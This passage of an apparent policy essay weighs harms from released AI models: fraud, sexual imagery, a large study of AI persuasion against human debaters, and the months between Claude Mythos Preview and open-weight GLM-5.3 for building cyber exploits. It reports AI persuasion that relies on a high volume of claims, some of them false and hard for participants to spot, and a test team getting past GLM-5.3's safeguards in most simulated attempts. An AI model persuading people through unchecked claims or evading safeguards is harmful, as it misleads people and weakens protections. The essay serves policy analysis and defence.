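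The figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, and banks changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much any one measure achieved. But capable text generators and voice cloners first became available for anyone to download during these years, so losses should have risen sharply if released models had overwhelmed the banks' defences.

These procedures protect only the payments they cover, so a person who buys gift cards for a caller or sends cryptocurrency gets no name check. They also work badly when the victim wants to pay. Someone who has spent months talking to a fake lover or investment adviser may ignore the bank's warning, because by then the fraud depends more on persuasion than on imitation.

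### AI against champion debaters

AISI and the University of Oxford have run the most thorough test so far of how persuasive AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

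The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters. Some groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them in advance. The table shows how many points each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of humans | Extra effect of AI |
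|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

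AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants largely couldn't tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

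The study tested only closed models as AI persuaders, so it doesn't show what a released model can do. But many models can write quickly and at length, and the best open models now match some of the older models in the study in general ability. Open models about as persuasive as those older ones probably exist already. It is less clear whether a much older open model would be persuasive enough, because early systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Models therefore seem to have become good enough at persuasion later than they did at making fake images.

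The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to a person's opinions. It could still do harm the day before an election, and weekly conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test repeated persuasion.

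An attacker would also struggle to get strangers to read political arguments for 14 minutes without paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reach may matter more than skill, and that platforms that verify their users can limit reach. Their test with the slower AI suggests that it might also help to cap how fast an unfamiliar account can write and how long its messages can be. Nobody has tested this outside the laboratory, and an attacker could respond by opening more accounts.

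### Whether warnings last

Warning people in advance that AI might deceive them requires few resources and no control over the models. Labelling messages as AI-generated looks unpromising, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make text less persuasive.

Training people beforehand can work for a while. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, had people play a short game that teaches the tricks behind false news. Players then rated false headlines as less reliable than people who had played Tetris did. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but without repeated testing it was no longer significant after two months. The experiments were small, with 150 to 200 people each, and used headlines rather than conversations with an AI model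 that can answer objections.

Evidence from workplaces is more discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten rounds of fake scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely than others to fall for the emails. Training given immediately after an employee fell for one made very little difference.

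Unlike a software fix, a warning therefore has to be repeated often because people forget it, and a released model can remain available after any number of warning campaigns have ended. A rule that a payment needs two signatures relies less on people's memory.

### Three different kinds of permanence

| Harm | Is an old model good enough? | Best defence | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery | Yes, since 2022 | Filtering the training data before release | Anyone whose photographs are online |
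| Fraud | Yes, for many scams | Procedures that don't rely on a voice, face or message | People and payments outside those procedures |
| Persuasion | Uncertain | None yet shown to last | Anyone willing to talk at length |

For abusive sexual imagery, the developer's choices before release matter most, because nobody can do much about the model afterwards. Stability AI showed with Stable Diffusion 2.0 that a developer can publish an image generator of little use for making such images, but it lost that benefit when it released SDXL.

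Banks and employers can do much to reduce the danger of fraud. They can act after a model is released, and can protect people against every model at once. A developer that publishes a voice cloner adds little danger where these protections are in place, but more elsewhere.

Persuasion is the hardest to judge, because the lasting effect of one conversation is small and nobody knows what effect hundreds of conversations would have. Researchers could answer two of the open questions by repeating the Oxford experiment with an open model and warning some participants two months beforehand.

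## What the delay after Claude Mythos Preview bought

In 2026, some software companies had almost five months to work with a model that could build complete attacks before anyone could download one of similar ability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. If Toner is right about the adaptation buffer, GLM-5.3 should have been less dangerous in August than it would have been in April.

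### From April to November

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and offers it to selected defenders | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stronger safeguards, to the public | 63 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights | 70 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 129 |
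| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 143 |
| Early November | Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are available to download | About 210 |

Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. They were to search their own systems and the free software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack.

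Anthropic ended the restriction when its safeguards were ready, whether or not defenders had finished their work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company said in late May that "swift progress" on safeguards would soon let it offer such models to all customers. Fable 5 followed in June. It passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also released the same model, with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Later in June, it suspended Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Fable was back in use by August.

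Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners tried it in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's announcement echoed Glasswing's language. They quote an analyst who believed no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights.

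Anthropic's restriction probably explains only a small part of the wait for an open model. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Z.ai would still have needed time to train GLM-5.3, although it might have finished sooner by training on Mythos Preview's answers. The restriction mainly determined who could use a model this strong in the meantime. For the first nine weeks, only Anthropic and the organisations it chose could.

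### The forecasts and the outcome

In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws. Lambert put the usual delay at 6 to 18 months. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security executive who said people at Anthropic had given the same range.

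All of the forecasts were slightly too optimistic about building exploits. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download a little under five months after Mythos Preview, was about level with it on ExploitBench. But ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, whereas Stamos was talking about finding flaws. On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, no open model had matched Mythos Preview by mid-October. Stamos's six months had passed by then, but Lambert's range could still prove right on that measure.

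Stamos also expected that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and use flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police. No public report shows this happening yet, though such attacks would be hard to report because they leave no traces.

For building exploits, the wait continued after June, when some people thought it had ended. GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and an attacker who needed a complete browser exploit gained much more from GLM-5.3 ten weeks later. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported researchers' concern about GLM-5.2 a week after its release, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in its headline that the model had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, linked the model to a warning that week from the cybersecurity agencies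 of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

The wait may also have been shorter for some flaws than for others. Nolan reports that the security firm AISLE gave open models the pieces of code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised in April, and the models could detect them. A skilled attacker could perhaps have cut a large program into pieces and given each one to a model. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan replied that the hard part is locating a flaw among millions of lines of code and then proving that it works. AISLE had already located the flawed code for the models.

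### Why Z.ai's scores and Epoch's index disagree

GLM-5.3 seems to match the best closed models in Z.ai's own results, while Epoch AI puts it half a year behind them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's figures for two tests.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

The CyberGym scores in the first column are weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has caught up. The test gives a model a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and the model has to trigger that flaw. As noze points out, this is different from finding a new one. All three models also score within a point of each other, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

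ExploitBench separates the models better, and Z.ai's figures for it look trustworthy, since the company gave its rival Kimi K3 32.2% and CAISI independently measured 32%. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is close to the 57% that CAISI gave Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. But by August the leading closed models had reached nearly 80%, and the blog jyn.dev reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100%.

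ExploitBench scores also understate the gap, because models get partial credit for unfinished attacks. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 completed about 5 attacks for every 41 attempts. In July, US and British government testers found that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, completed an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored about 70% as high as Mythos 5 but apparently completed only a quarter as many attacks as the most capable closed models, though the two sets of testers may have counted attempts differently.

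These results are compatible. GLM-5.3 matches the leading models at triggering known flaws, but it is about four months behind at building exploits and six to seven months behind on Epoch's broader index. Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks in particular, so we would expect it to do best on tests that resemble its training.

GLM-5.3 was also well ahead of other open models. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 tasks in the government test. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero on the private Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 scored 4%. An attacker who wanted this ability from an open model in September therefore had no substitute for GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's decision about when to publish mattered more than general rankings would suggest. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have changed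 this in November, but no comparable hacking results for them seem to be public.

### Flaws found, flaws repaired and defenders left out

Anthropic published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues write that the company had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". They say the head start let Glasswing's partners find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

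That number counts flaws found, not flaws repaired. People also have to check whether the flaws a model reports are real. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym describes 759 crashes that yielded only 9 confirmed new flaws. Glasswing's partners may have checked their findings before counting them, but checking 10,000 flaws would take a lot of skilled work.

The clearest evidence of repair comes from Mozilla, which in a single April release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mosk's comparison suggests that other firms with early access benefited too. OpenAI runs a similar programme for defenders, Daybreak, but does not appear to have published how many flaws Daybreak has helped to repair.

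The blog jyn.dev praises both programmes but argues that the hard part is getting fixes onto the machines that need them. A fix to the Linux kernel, for example, doesn't help a power company that runs Windows Server 2012.

Many defenders had no access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Nolan reports that some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release the model so everyone could search their own code. Saxe complained in June that the United States had denied defenders its best model just as attackers gained GLM-5.2. Fable 5 did not fully resolve this complaint because it routed cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

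The critics have a good point that wider access would have helped organisations that write software. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program could have repaired flaws that nobody at a large company looked for. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it offered to scan such volunteers' code with one of its models, and that offer may have reached some of them. But wider access would also have meant more customers to watch and more chances for misuse. It would have done little for organisations that only use software and can't repair it. jyn.dev warns that hospitals and local governments are unlikely to find the money for security work without government help.

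### Attacks since the release

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) cites an essay by Lambert for this, and Lambert thinks the lack of attributed attacks weakens the case for banning open models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

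Lambert is right that the evidence of harm is missing, but a month is a short time. WannaCry appeared about a month after EternalBlue leaked, and EternalBlue was a finished exploit, whereas someone with GLM-5.3 has to build one first. The cases from Taiwan and from Unit 42 show that attackers were using other open models by then, and an investigator who finds a new exploit often can't tell which model helped write it.

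A quiet autumn would not prove that Glasswing worked either, because most months passed without a catastrophic attack long before anyone had a model like Mythos Preview. In a ChinaTalk interview, Saxe discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s never arrived. He thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, partly because it lets them remove flaws in large numbers, but he expects governments to train open models such as GLM into much stronger weapons.

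Nobody can know what would have happened if Mythos Preview had gone on general sale in April 2026. Attackers might have misused it before Anthropic could ban them, but thousands more defenders would also have had it. Mosk's Chinese and Russian firms, which had no early access, are the closest comparison group, but they differ from the American firms in many other ways.

Researchers could still measure part of what defenders gained by running GLM-5.3 on the last version of Firefox from before 7 April and on a current one. They would give the model the same budget for each version and no access to later fixes, then count the flaws it found. If it found 50 in the old version and 10 in the new one, Mozilla's repairs would have removed most of what the model could attack, even allowing for flaws in new code. The test would not show how many of those repairs Mozilla would have made without Glasswing.

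### What two weeks, two months and six months can achieve

The worked estimate roughly shows how much each delay helps defenders. The middle columns show the share of targets still exposed on release day if defenders start work when the delay begins and 10% of targets are never repaired. The repair speeds are assumptions, as before. The last column is based on the update times for different kinds of software.

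| Delay | Exposed share halves every three months | Exposed share halves every month | What defenders have time to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 91% | 75% | Ship fixes for flaws they already know about to browsers and managed office computers |
| Two months | 67% | 33% | Search a large program, fix much of what they find and begin updating business software |
| Six months | 33% | 11% | Update most business software and redesign some weak parts |

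These percentages cover only targets that existed when the delay began, so they exclude new flaws in new code. Repairable targets count as repaired only once users have the fix.

A two-week delay is more useful than it looks, because it removes the period when most targets are exposed. If a substitute would have arrived six months after the original release date, the delay cuts the release's added harm from 3.5 months to about 3.1 months. Anthropic's first search of Firefox took two weeks, so a prepared company can learn a lot in that time, though it can't fix everything.

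Z.ai used part of its two-week delay to strengthen safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The time security partners spent searching for flaws was probably more useful, because repairing a flaw also protects people from every later model. Z.ai's delay was voluntary. According to The Next Web, the White House's framework for reviewing closed models reportedly does not cover open ones, so the next developer may not wait.

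Two months is enough for a well-funded company to greatly improve its own products, as Mozilla did in April. But Mozilla had already built and tested its search system with an older model. A company that first had to find staff and build the tools might spend most of the two months getting ready. For smaller organisations, the value of such a delay depends on what they had prepared beforehand.

Six months should in principle be enough to protect well-maintained software against GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is no stronger than Mythos Preview, so the partners had a model that could find most of the flaws it can find. But Epoch AI's attacks on current versions of Firefox succeeded in September and October, five to six months after Mozilla's large April release. More time might have helped Mozilla find the unpublished flaw that some of those attacks used, but it would not have closed the patch gap.

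Stamos described two ways the next few years could go. In the better one, models have passed human ability and there is a huge but finite number of flaws to find, so defenders who fix them all are fairly safe. In the worse one, each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, so the repairs made with Mythos Preview would protect people much less against open models that match its successors. jyn.dev predicts a GLM model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027. If that is right, defenders who can use Astra have roughly a year to find the flaws that such a model could find.

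The length of the delay matters much less for equipment that people seldom update. A specialist quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap open models to do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices such as security cameras, door controls and heating systems, because owners often don't know what they have installed and rarely patch it.
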